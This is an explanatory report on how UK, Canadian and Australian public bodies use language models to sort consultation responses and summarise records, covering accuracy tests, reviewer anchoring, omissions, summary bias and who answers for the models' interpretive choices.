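# Human review and responsibility in AI-assisted government reporting

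## Government reports, the tools that help write them, and what responsibility means

A government report is a document that a public body publishes or relies on as its own account of facts, evidence or public views. Examples include consultation summaries, inquiry reports, evidence reviews and digests of case files. Public bodies in several countries now use language models to prepare parts of these reports. These AI systems, which power tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, produce text by predicting likely continuations. An official still approves the finished document, but a model may already have determined what it includes, how it groups the material and how it phrases the findings. Responsibility for those choices is an ethical, legal and political question, and a practical one for the office that publishes the report.

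A review of the water industry in England and Wales shows how the question comes up. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, led by Sir Jon Cunliffe for the UK and Welsh governments, asked the public how to improve the sector's regulation. Its *Final Summary of Responses* (2025) counts 50,114 responses, all but 1,769 of which came through campaigns run by four organisations. The Commission's secretariat found the "key themes" in the free-text answers using Consult, a tool the UK government built to sort consultation responses. According to the UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

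The product was a set of ranked lists. One question asked which outcome of the water system mattered most, and 361 people who chose "other" explained what they meant. The Independent Water Commission reported their top five themes as nationalisation (19% of responses), safe and clean water (16%), climate resilience (11%), holistic water management (10%), and regulation and accountability (9%). That July, Cunliffe signed the foreword to the Commission's *Final Report* (2025), thanking the more than 50,000 respondents and his secretariat. The Commission submitted the report to the two governments, which were to respond and consult on proposals, possibly including new laws.

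The Independent Water Commission has described its analysis in two statements that can both be accurate, but neither identifies who chose the main themes. In its account of its method, the Commission credits the secretariat with the analysis and the tool with support. The official page for its *Independent Commission for Water* call for evidence states that the responses "have been analysed by the Independent Water Commission". Respondents were not asked to vote on "holistic water management" as a heading. The model may have generated it, following instructions that engineers wrote, and secretariat staff could have changed it, or read it and left it alone. Cunliffe put his name to a report that drew on the result.

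### What the reports are for

According to the Scottish Government's public guidance, a consultation lets people comment on plans and share experience or ideas "that help inform decision-makers". The consultation report presents those responses to people who will not read the originals. Ministers rely on it when they choose between options, and legislators and courts may later use it to see what a department knew. Respondents check it for signs that somebody read what they sent.

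These readers can want different things from the same document. Colson and Geeson (2017), in *Better consultations, better evidence*, interviewed civil servants, a contractor and outside respondents for the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. Respondents often saw a consultation as a democratic exercise in which numbers count, while the civil servants wanted evidence they could check and use. Most officials in charge of a policy worked from a summary instead of reading every response, so a point the summary left out was unlikely to reach them. Some interviewees also worried that bland summaries deprive future policy-makers of a usable record.

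### How officials made reports before AI

According to the MHRA interviews, teams followed much the same routine. One or more people read every response, logged it in a table and wrote two or three lines on what it contained. When there were too many responses, a department might pay a contractor to do this. Officials then discussed the summary and individual responses that contained relevant evidence, and decided whether to amend the policy. The advice to ministers and the government's published response drew on the same summary.

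For larger exercises, the staff needed a theme list, a set of categories for sorting the responses, which researchers call a coding frame or codebook. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how social researchers build one by hand. They read a sample, attach short descriptive codes to passages, group the codes into broader themes, and revise the groups through discussion. The department's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses, though some researchers keep reading until new responses stop yielding new themes. Researchers then apply the finished list to the remaining responses. NatureScot's *Methodology for analysing consultation responses* (2025) includes a spreadsheet template with one response per row and one code per column, where the analyst types a "1" wherever a code applies.

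Processing consultation responses this way was slow and expensive. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*, a directory entry for the government's tool, reports that 30,000 responses take 25 analysts three months. An archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, puts the cost at up to £100,000 per consultation, often paid to outside consultants. Estimates of the annual national cost range from £20 million on the archived page to £80 million in the directory entry, partly because the two assume different numbers of consultations.

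Typically, junior staff or contractors wrote the draft, senior officials commented, and someone with authority gave sign-off (approval for release). The institution then appeared as the author, and individual analysts were often not identified, even when people did every step. The Scottish Government's *Equally Safe* consultation analysis, on forensic medical services, begins its account of the method with "A coding framework was developed" and does not identify who developed it. Readers could still assume that a person had, and that a manager could find out who.

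### What a language model does in this work

Engineers train a language model on a very large body of text until it becomes good at predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Further training shapes those predictions so that they read as answers to instructions. The user supplies a prompt, meaning an instruction and any documents it refers to, and the model generates its answer one piece at a time. If an official pastes in 200 comments and asks for the main themes, the model produces a plausible answer. Unless the prompt defines "main", patterns learned in training determine which themes count as main, and a second run may produce a somewhat different list.

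Governments use these models for three jobs when preparing reports. The first is sorting, as in the water review. Canada's innovation department, ISED, similarly used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find common themes in responses to the consultation on its national AI strategy, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

Redbox, another UK government tool, summarised documents for officials. It had 5,330 users at its peak, but the government ended its development as commercial products such as Copilot took over. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises committee amendments.

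In drafting, the model writes new text for an official to revise. Stokel-Walker reports that New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which writes the country's laws, has tested a system that produces first drafts of the notes explaining a bill clause by clause. The three jobs overlap, since a theme label is a very short summary and a summary is often the first draft of a chapter.

Official policy on these uses usually follows the augment-not-decide principle, under which AI may assist officials but must not make decisions or replace their judgement. It also calls for human review, in which a person checks the tool's output before anyone uses or publishes it. DSIT, the UK's technology department, states in its transparency record for *Consult* that the tool makes no decisions and that users can edit any output they disagree with.

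### Four kinds of interpretive choice

An interpretive choice is one that competent people preparing a report could make differently. The four kinds are inclusion, classification, weight and wording. Suppose someone had written to the water review, "My bill has doubled, the river is filthy and the owners live abroad."

Inclusion concerns what gets into the report. An analyst might report the complaint about bills and drop the remark about foreign owners. Some omission is unavoidable, and careful authors admit to it. EKOS, the contractor that did the analysis for the Scottish Government's *Long term conditions framework*, looked for the most common themes and warned readers that it had not reported every point. But frequency is only one way to decide what to include. In ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article for Singapore's civil service, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez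 and Elena Glassman give the example of meeting notes that record the final consensus and leave out the dissent. Those notes would suit a reader who needs the action points but not one who needs to know about the objections.

The same comment also needs a category, and assigning one is called classification. The comment could go under "nationalisation", "regulation and accountability", "safe and clean water", or all three. Analysts for one Scottish Government consultation noted that a response might appear under more than one theme, but they grouped responses by the main theme in each, so someone had to judge which theme that was.

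EKOS gave every response equal weight, whether it came from an individual or an organisation. For the civil servants whom Colson and Geeson interviewed, one response with new evidence could have more effect than a hundred objections without any. Each approach has a rationale, but the two could produce quite different reports from the same responses.

Two summaries of the same twenty comments might also differ in wording. One might say "some respondents raised affordability" and the other "respondents said they could no longer pay". In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) accused the Canadian government of choosing softer wording. He compared its summary of 32 papers from its AI advisers with the papers themselves, and argued that the summary had turned blunt advice about slow procurement and failed commercialisation into a balanced list of priorities. His comparison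 relied on summaries he had generated with ChatGPT and Perplexity, which involve their own choices of wording. This kind of comparison also cannot establish whether a model or an official softened the advice.

Clerical work has a right answer that a second person can confirm. Copying the closing date of a consultation and adding up the number of emails are both clerical. When DSIT tested Consult against human labellers, the labellers made clerical errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. They also disagreed with each other about themes, far more often than these errors could explain. The Department for Transport's evaluators say that in such cases "experts legitimately disagree".

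It is easy to mistake judgement for administration. Ian Murray, the UK's digital government minister, described Consult as taking on "the basic admin". Moving 50,000 responses into a database fits that description, but drawing up the categories does not. Percentages can mislead in the same way. The figure in "nationalisation, 19%" depends on which comments a person or tool classed as being about nationalisation, even though it looks like simple arithmetic.

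Even choosing a tool can require interpretation. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used four AI methods to read 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for preferring one method, so people had to choose.

An embedded judgement is an interpretive choice that a model makes before an official first sees its output. For example, an official who opens a finished list of themes sees only the headings the model kept, and has to look for others it could have included.

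### Three questions inside "who owns it?"

Asking who owns a judgement in a report means asking who made it, who adopted it, and who must answer for it.

Who made a choice in an analysis depends on how the choice came about. In a manual analysis, a person or a small team normally made it, even if the report names nobody. With a language model, the choice may result from the combined actions of the company that trained the model, the engineers who wrote the prompts and the official who uploaded the files, none of whom had that particular choice in mind. Theories of responsibility differ on whether anyone can be responsible for a choice with that kind of origin.

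Adoption means taking an output as one's own, whoever or whatever produced it. Officials did this long before AI, whenever they put a contractor's draft into a departmental report. New Zealand's guidance for public servants, Digital.govt.nz's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, sets a standard for doing this well: officials should "understand, check and agree with the outputs". In its worked scenario, an official uses AI to shorten a long public document for a website, tells a manager, asks a colleague to review the summary, and publishes it only after checking that it is accurate, culturally appropriate and not missing key context. By publishing the summary, the official adopts it, even though the model wrote it. Sign-off usually marks adoption formally, though a person can sign a 400-page report without considering every judgement in it.

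A minister may have to defend a theme list that a model produced and an analyst adopted. The most useful definition of this kind of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens thought the word had become a vague compliment for good government, so he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and reach a verdict, which may have consequences for the actor.

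The actor can be one official or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Usually the actor first tells the forum what it did, then the forum questions the account and judges it. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or disciplinary action, or informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. An audit office that can only recommend changes, and must rely on parliament to press for them, still counts as a forum.

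His definition excludes two things that people often call accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because there may be no particular person or body that examines it or can demand an explanation. Consulting the public does not qualify either, because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability in this sense concerns past conduct.

The Canadian consultation fits most of the definition. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, and BetaKit objected that the report did not make clear who held this view, or how many. A news outlet can be a forum, the department is an actor, and its use of the phrase is conduct that needs justifying. The definition also requires an obligation, formal or informal, which would exist only if somebody at ISED felt bound to reply.

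## Sorting responses and records into categories and counts

Before a department can write that respondents "strongly emphasized" something, it has to sort and count the responses. Consult is the sorting tool with the fullest public documentation. The Incubator for AI, a team inside DSIT, built it and has tested it on live exercises for the Scottish Government, the water review and the Department for Work and Pensions. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team was still testing it on a small number of live consultations in September 2026, was accepting no new ones, and planned a wider release for 2027. The sorting code is public in the team's *ThemeFinder* package, where the developers advise against using it for anything critical yet.

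### How Consult builds a theme list

Consult runs a chain of prompts. At each step the software fills a template with responses, splits them into batches if there are too many for one prompt, and passes the model's output to the next step. DSIT describes six steps in its transparency record, using an imagined consultation on advertising unhealthy food as an example.

The chain starts with question expansion, in which the model rewrites a question such as "Do you agree with this proposal?" into a longer version that makes sense by itself, usually drawing on a summary of the consultation's aims. Officials shape how the question is interpreted when they write the summary, and the model shapes it again by keeping only some of that context. Later steps apply this version to everyone's answers, including those of people who understood the question differently.

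In the sentiment analysis step, the model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, using labels the prompt writers chose. A response from someone who supports restrictions on junk-food adverts but thinks the proposed ones start too late in the evening could receive either label. The software groups responses by label before it looks for themes, so the label affects the themes as well as the tally of supporters and opponents.

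Topic generation produces a list of themes for each batch, such as "freedom of choice" or "making healthy food cheaper". The main choice is how broad a theme should be. Complaints about small print, missing calorie counts and confusing traffic-light symbols might become three themes or one called "descriptive food labelling". The prompt writers give the model general guidance on this, and the model settles the individual cases.

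The next step, condensation, merges the batch lists into one much shorter list. When the model treats two themes as the same, every later count combines them. ThemeFinder also has an optional step that reduces the list to a target number of themes. Whoever runs the software sets that number, which can determine whether a less common theme stays on the list.

Refinement then rewrites the themes in neutral language, removing words that imply agreement or disagreement. A theme like "adults should decide for themselves what to eat" might become "freedom of choice". The engineers decided on neutral wording once, for every consultation. It avoids headings that favor one position, but a neutral heading can cover people who want opposite things. A reader who sees that 30% of responses mentioned freedom of choice also needs the agreement labels to know what those people wanted.

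The last step is mapping, in which the model assigns each response to any number of themes, or to none, and gives a reason. The model may make many thousands of these classification choices. The reasons can help officials spot a misreading, but they are also generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at the label. When the Department for Transport built its own tool, its developers looked for a better warning sign in the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, which they hoped would be lower for doubtful labels. In their tests, the probabilities were close to 100% for every label, including those that human reviewers thought were wrong.

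Officials have most influence just before mapping, when they approve the theme list. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Policy staff knew which decisions the analysis had to support, information the model lacked. They read the proposed themes, a longer list from before condensation, and example responses for each theme. They discussed changes as a group, an engineer updated the list, and they repeated the process until everyone was content. For example, they split a theme covering all "protected characteristics" (legal categories such as age, disability and race) into a separate theme for each.

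The staff also found the work exhausting. Each round was as hard as the one before, and because nobody could edit the themes after sign-off, they felt the list had to be perfect. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not scale. In hindsight, the staff thought they had changed too much, and they advised other departments to trust the tool's first list more. This would save time but leave more of the interpretation to the model.

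The public record makes it hard to establish exactly which model produced the categories and counts. DSIT's entry, published in May 2025, lists GPT-4o, an OpenAI model running on Microsoft's Azure service. The "model version" it gives, 2024-02-01, is actually the version of the interface that the software uses to reach the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o three months later and has since issued several versions of it. ThemeFinder now also works with models from Google, Anthropic and other developers, so the 2025 entry cannot show which model a later consultation used. The difference could matter, because the Department for Transport's developers found that small changes to a prompt altered their results, and they had to rewrite and retest their prompts whenever they changed models.

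### Measuring agreement with a reviewer

Most published tests concern the mapping step. They start from an existing theme list and check whether the tool puts responses under the same headings as a person would. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

Makinson and colleagues give an example in which the tool assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Everything the tool assigned was right, so its precision is 2/2, or 1. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. Counting the themes directly gives the same result:

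F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly added + missed) = 2×2 / (2×2 + 0 + 1) = 0.8

The evaluators calculate this for each response and then take the average, leaving out responses to which nobody assigned a theme.

The score gives every theme equal importance, so if C were a safety problem that only three people had noticed, missing it would lower the score no more than missing a routine complaint about fees. The score also treats the reviewer's answer as correct, although Makinson and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. And a high score is not evidence that the themes were well chosen, because a tool could sort every response correctly into a poor set of themes.

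### The Scottish test

The cosmetic procedures consultation had about 2,000 responses and six open questions. It was the first live consultation to use Consult, so Scottish Government staff checked every response, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). Six reviewers divided the work. For each response, a reviewer saw the tool's themes already ticked on screen, changed any that seemed wrong, and saved the result.

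Makinson and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.76. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so the tool's counts tended to be too low by the reviewers' standard.

The evaluators argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than the exact counts, and they describe the effect on rankings as negligible. Themes moved about one place or less on average, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places, in lists of 12 to 18 themes.

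Question 2, which the evaluators chose as their illustration because it had the fewest themes, shows how a small change in ranking can matter. The tool assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277. The reviewers removed A from 84 responses and added it to 16, leaving 250. They removed B from 18 and added it to 70, bringing it to 329. The evaluators describe the top three themes as unchanged, and the same three do remain at the top, but the first two swapped places. A consultation report that named the most common theme would have named A using the tool's count and B using the reviewers' count.

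These corrections were also concentrated in a few themes. Theme A accounted for more than half of all removals on question 2, and the other questions showed similar patterns. Makinson and colleagues see this as an advantage because reviewers could find and fix a few troublesome themes early. Until someone does, the errors push a count in one direction instead of cancelling out.

The largest disagreement was over the label "Other", which marked responses that gave a relevant reason not covered by any of the themes. The tool applied it 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given", because they had found a reason in a response that the tool had classed as containing no clear reason.

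Some of those 793 labels were reviewers' mistakes, and some marked a negative attitude rather than a missing theme. When the staff went back over these responses, they often found a suitable theme in the long list that was missing from the final one. The staff had edited and approved the final list, so the model was not the only cause of these omissions. When the final list lacks a theme, the tool rarely flags the gap, and the views that belonged there do not appear in the ranking.

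The design of the test may also have made the tool look more accurate than it was. Reviewers edited its answers instead of coding the responses from scratch, so they may have accepted themes they would never have chosen on their own. Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to an initial value anchoring. The 60% figure therefore measures how often reviewers left the tool's answer unchanged. The Scottish test could not measure how often they would have reached the same answer independently.

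### How much people disagree with each other

The strongest point in the tool's favour is that human coders also disagree. In an early test, DSIT asked two policy advisers to label responses to three questions from a consultation they had worked on, and treated a senior adviser's answers as correct. The two advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70–73% of the time. The tool matched them 62% of the time, which was also how often the two advisers matched each other. DSIT points out that these figures don't count partial matches, so they understate agreement in every comparison.

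For the water review, the Incubator for AI compared Consult with two groups of reviewers. The UK government reports that Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups had a score of 0.74 against each other. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim Summary of Responses* described the result as "a high level of alignment" and relied on it to justify using the tool.

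In another comparison from the water evaluation, the tool agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage because the tool had two chances to match a group, and each group had only one. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, the tool could match at most one group on the 45% of responses where the groups disagreed. Its average agreement with a single group would then be between about 61% and 69%, which would reduce its lead from 28 percentage points to between 6 and 14.

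A larger test followed, using the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on changes to health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for that department covers 87,738 answers to 17 questions, checked by 125 reviewers. In the first phase, two people independently reviewed each of 17,000 answers, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second, one person reviewed each of the remaining 70,738, and the tool's F1 score was 0.816. The evaluators concluded that Consult was more similar to the reviewers than the reviewers were to each other.

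Part of that result could come from the reviewers starting with the tool's themes on the screen in both phases. Suppose the tool assigns A and B to an answer, one reviewer adds C, and the other adds D. The tool scores 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score only 0.67 against each other, because they share two themes and differ on two. Both reviewers thought the tool had missed a theme, yet it agrees more with each of them than they do with each other, because both began with its answer. If both had added C, the reviewers would have agreed perfectly and the tool would have looked worse by comparison. The low score between reviewers is therefore evidence that people differ, but it is a poor benchmark for a tool whose answers they were editing.

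Policy experts also gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the second phase may have used a better list. The scores for a set of campaign responses suggest that the conditions in each phase mattered a great deal. These responses included answers about what losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would mean for the respondent or someone they cared for. In the first phase, the tool scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The evaluators call these findings encouraging but do not explain why the score almost doubled.

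Other results from the benefits test were more reassuring. Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers as "None of the above", which suggests that the theme list had fewer gaps than the Scottish one. Themes moved half a place in the rankings on average. The evaluators left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, reasoning that rare themes have little effect on the overall interpretation. Leaving these out suits a reader who wants to know what most people said, but it would not suit the medicines regulator's officials, who cared more about new evidence than about numbers.

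Reviewers in Scotland also liked the tool because they felt it reduced their own bias, since the themes came from the responses instead of from what officials expected to find. One said that it "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent". This was the impression of a handful of policy staff, and the evaluators did not measure bias in the theme list. The impression is plausible, because a team working from a sample may stop looking once the expected themes appear, whereas Consult draws on every response. However, the reviewers could not easily see any slant in the model or the prompts, which would affect every response in the same way.

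### The Department for Transport's tool

The UK Department for Transport (DfT) built its Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, using Google's Gemini models. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reports that the department had rolled out the tool by April 2026. A single DfT consultation can attract more than 100,000 free-text responses.

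The tool follows the same broad sequence as Consult, with some differences. The model searches for themes in several separate runs, each with the responses in a different order, and a further step merges the results. The tool also looks for what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people raised but that could matter to policy. Officials read a random sample of responses before they settle the theme list. When mapping responses to themes, the tool assigns a theme only if most model runs agree on it.

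The Department for Transport also ran a blind test, which the published Consult evaluations lacked. People and the tool each coded the same 11 sets of answers without seeing the other's work. In a live test, social researchers edited the tool's answers, much as the reviewers had in Scotland.

| Evaluation | How people produced the comparison | Answers compared | F1 for mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
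| Incubator for AI, benefits consultation | Edited the tool's answers | 70,738 | 0.816 |
| Department for Transport, live design | Edited the tool's answers | 720 | 0.93 |
| Department for Transport, blind design | Coded without seeing the tool's answers | 9,098 | 0.75 |

The gap between 0.93 and 0.75 is consistent with anchoring, a risk the department acknowledges. However, anchoring cannot be held responsible for the whole gap, because the two designs used different questions and different people. Still, a department deciding how far to trust unreviewed mappings should give more weight to the lower figure.

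The transport tool also tended to assign extra themes, whereas Consult's reviewers mostly had to add themes that Consult had missed. In the blind test, the transport tool found 90% of the themes that people had assigned, but only 71% of its own assignments matched theirs. Researchers in the live trial complained that it sometimes "read too much between the lines". Two departments using different tools could therefore publish different percentages from similar responses.

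The department measured agreement using Cohen's kappa and a related statistic, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across ten questions, agreement was 0.52 between people and 0.56 between the tool and people, but most of those people were paid online workers. On the one question where the department's own researchers had coded answers without seeing the tool's coding, agreement was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between the tool and the researchers. That result is tentative because it rests on only 50 answers, but it suggests that human disagreement is a weaker defence of the tool when the people are trained researchers who have worked out a theme list together.

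Finding themes was harder to test than mapping them. In the blind design, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes on the human lists, or 75%. About half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on those lists. Some of these may have been real themes that people had overlooked, others too minor to list, and others inventions. The department did not distinguish between these possibilities, and it used another language model to judge which themes matched. When officials edited the tool's list in live use, they kept enough of it that the score rose to 90%.

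The developers are unusually open about having had to decide what counts as a theme and how specific it should be, and they consulted social researchers about these choices. When they tried the tool on past consultations, some of the lists written by people had headings as general as "Benefits (general)", where the tool named particular benefits. Neither version is wrong, but a tool's default level of detail becomes the starting point for every consultation that uses it, and an official who has never seen the alternative has little reason to question it.

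Both developers checked whether their tools treated some respondents worse than others. The Department for Transport found no consistent pattern by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. But it recruited respondents through an online research panel, which probably included few people who struggle with written English. It also tested only the mapping, and the theme list used for mapping may already omit a group's concerns. The Incubator for AI partly checked for such omissions by comparing how often "None of the above" applied to disabled and non-disabled respondents. The rates were almost identical, at 4.41% and 4.39%.

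The department concentrates human effort on the theme list. Checking which themes the model assigns to each response is optional, although officials still read responses when they choose quotations and write the report. This is a defensible use of limited time, since errors in the list affect every later step. However, a model may classify most responses without anyone checking the result, which is relevant to the duty to consider what people have said.

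Labelling errors also make the published numbers less certain. The department's tool calculates a range around each percentage by repeatedly resampling the responses after the model has labelled them. The range shows how much the percentage might change with a different set of respondents, but it does not account for wrong labels. If the model misreads a common phrase in the same way every time, the range can be narrow even though the percentage is misleading.

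The department's internal guidance sensibly recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to take part in consultations and coding contains errors. The Independent Water Commission, by contrast, published exact percentages for its themes. A percentage suggests more precision than the sorting can support, but "a dominant view" doesn't tell the reader how many people held it, which was BetaKit's complaint about the Canadian report.

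### Extracting data from scanned records

Sorting opinions requires a lot of interpretation, while turning old records into data seems much more clerical. The Incubator for AI has also built Extract, a tool that helps councils in England convert scanned planning documents and maps into digital records. In this work, copying a reference number or decision date is usually clerical.

Turning planning records into data still requires people to make some choices. On a map at a scale of 1:10,000, a pen line half a millimetre thick covers five metres of ground, and the digital boundary must be placed somewhere within that width. If the line marks a conservation area, its exact position could determine whether a householder needs permission for work that a neighbour can do freely. A file may also contain an original order and a later amendment, so someone must work out which is in force. The system's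 designers also decide which details to extract. A planning officer's margin note explaining why the boundary bends around a particular house may have no field to go in, in which case anyone relying on the data alone will not know the note existed.

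## Summarising: what is kept, dropped and reworded

A summary can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, because anyone who shortens a text has to leave things out, merge similar points, replace specifics with general statements and decide what comes first. A database can lose a planning officer's margin note because it has no field for it, but summaries lose this kind of detail even when there is room to keep it.

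### Three accurate summaries of the same responses

Suppose a council proposes closing its high street to cars on Saturdays and receives 100 responses. Forty-six people support the closure outright, and another 22 support it only if the council adds disabled parking nearby. Twenty-eight oppose it because they expect shops to lose trade. The last four oppose it because they are disabled and could no longer reach the only pharmacy. A model or an official could summarise these responses in any of the following ways.

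| Summary | Responses behind it | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| "More than two-thirds of respondents supported the closure." | 46 + 22 = 68 | The plan is popular |
| "Most respondents opposed the closure or wanted changes to it." | 22 + 28 + 4 = 54 | The plan needs more work |
| "Disabled residents said they would be unable to reach the pharmacy." | 4 | The plan would cut people off from an essential service |

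The first summary counts the 22 people who attached a condition to their support as supporters and drops the condition, while the second groups them with the opponents. The third picks out one objection but leaves out how many people raised it, so "disabled residents" could mean four people or every disabled person in the town. If the council had asked only for points that at least 5% of respondents raised, the pharmacy would not appear.

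A reviewer who checked any of these sentences against the responses would find evidence for it. To see the problem, the reviewer would need to know what the other responses contained. Software that looks for invented facts would also miss the problem, because none of the facts are invented.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue in ETHOS that omissions usually do more harm than irrelevant additions, since readers can skip what they don't need but may never notice what is missing. In their example, a case worker relies on a summary of someone's history. If it omits that the person supports a relative with a severe chronic condition, the case worker may wrongly assume that the person has time and money to spare.

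### From the Australian trial to newer models

In early 2024, Amazon ran one of the first government trials to compare a model's summaries with those of staff. The trial was for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, and used five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces an account of it from the news site Crikey. Amazon's team tried several models and chose Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta. They asked it to summarise each submission with a focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and to include page references and context.

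Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority did the same task. Five reviewers then marked all the summaries without being told that AI had written some, although three said they had guessed. Johnson (2024) reports in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* that the staff summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the model's scored 35 (47%). The staff did better on every criterion.

The reviewers found that the model often missed emphasis, nuance and context, and sometimes dwelt on side issues. They thought its summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check the facts and the original submissions sometimes made the point better. The trial report cautioned that it had tested one model at one point in time, and predicted that later models would do better. The scores are weak evidence about the models available in 2026. The trial's design is still good because the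 staff wrote their summaries independently, unlike the reviewers who edited Consult's answers.

Newer models can still lose nuance. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader in the summary than in the original. For example, a study might find that a drug reduced pain among its participants, and a summary might then state that the drug reduces pain, which extends the claim to patients who were not studied.

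Most of the models made this kind of change even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in ones written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models are now outdated, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but a department cannot assume that an upgrade will make its summaries more faithful. Overgeneralisation matters most in evidence reviews, where a minister may need to know whether a scheme worked in two towns or works in general.

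Summaries can also describe similar people differently. Sam Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made versions with the gender swapped, and had several models summarise both sets. With Google's Gemma model, the summaries for men focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language. Those for women more often played down their needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences.

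Councils allocate care according to need, so a milder description could lead to less care, although Rickman measured only the summaries, not the decisions that followed. A social worker reading one woman's file would probably not notice the pattern, because the summary might describe her fairly. Rickman could see it because he had hundreds of matching summaries in which only the gender had changed. To find this kind of slant, a department has to run a similar comparison before it gives the tool to staff.

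### How the Home Office summarises asylum interviews

The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool is the most consequential summarising tool with a substantial public record. It produces an internal report on one person rather than a published report on evidence or public opinion, but in both cases a model shortens a long source and an official uses the short version to understand it. The main difference is that respondents can read a published consultation report and object if it misrepresents them, whereas few people read an internal summary.

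Officials deciding an asylum claim have to establish whether the claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. Much of the evidence comes from an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The tool produces a short summary of the transcript for the decision-maker. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the result of a six-month investigation by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as GPT-4o. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot see what the model is instructed to look for.

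Suppose a claimant says, "Police came to my brother's house, I think in March, and asked for me by name." A summary might read, "Police visited the claimant's brother in March." This omits that the police were looking for the claimant and states a guess about the month as fact, though most readers would accept it as a fair short version. If a letter on the file dates the visit to April, the claimant could seem inconsistent to anyone who relied on the summary.

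The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. On average, those with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Participants recorded these times themselves in case logs.

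Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers received it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions from each group and found that a similar proportion met its quality standard. This is encouraging, but decision-makers received only summaries that a specialist had approved, so the trial did not test what happens when they receive one that a specialist would have removed.

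The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often repeat. The survey had only 26 responses, so 23% is about six people. The more favourable finding, that 77% thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, comes from about 20 people. Only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information. None of the people interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people may not be able to tell when a summary has led them to overlook something.

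### The case for the tool, and the 23 minutes

The Home Office argues that the summary helps officials find their way around a case and does not replace any part of the decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, described the tool as "an aid to case working" and said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. The department's quality checks also cover whether officials have considered every document submitted.

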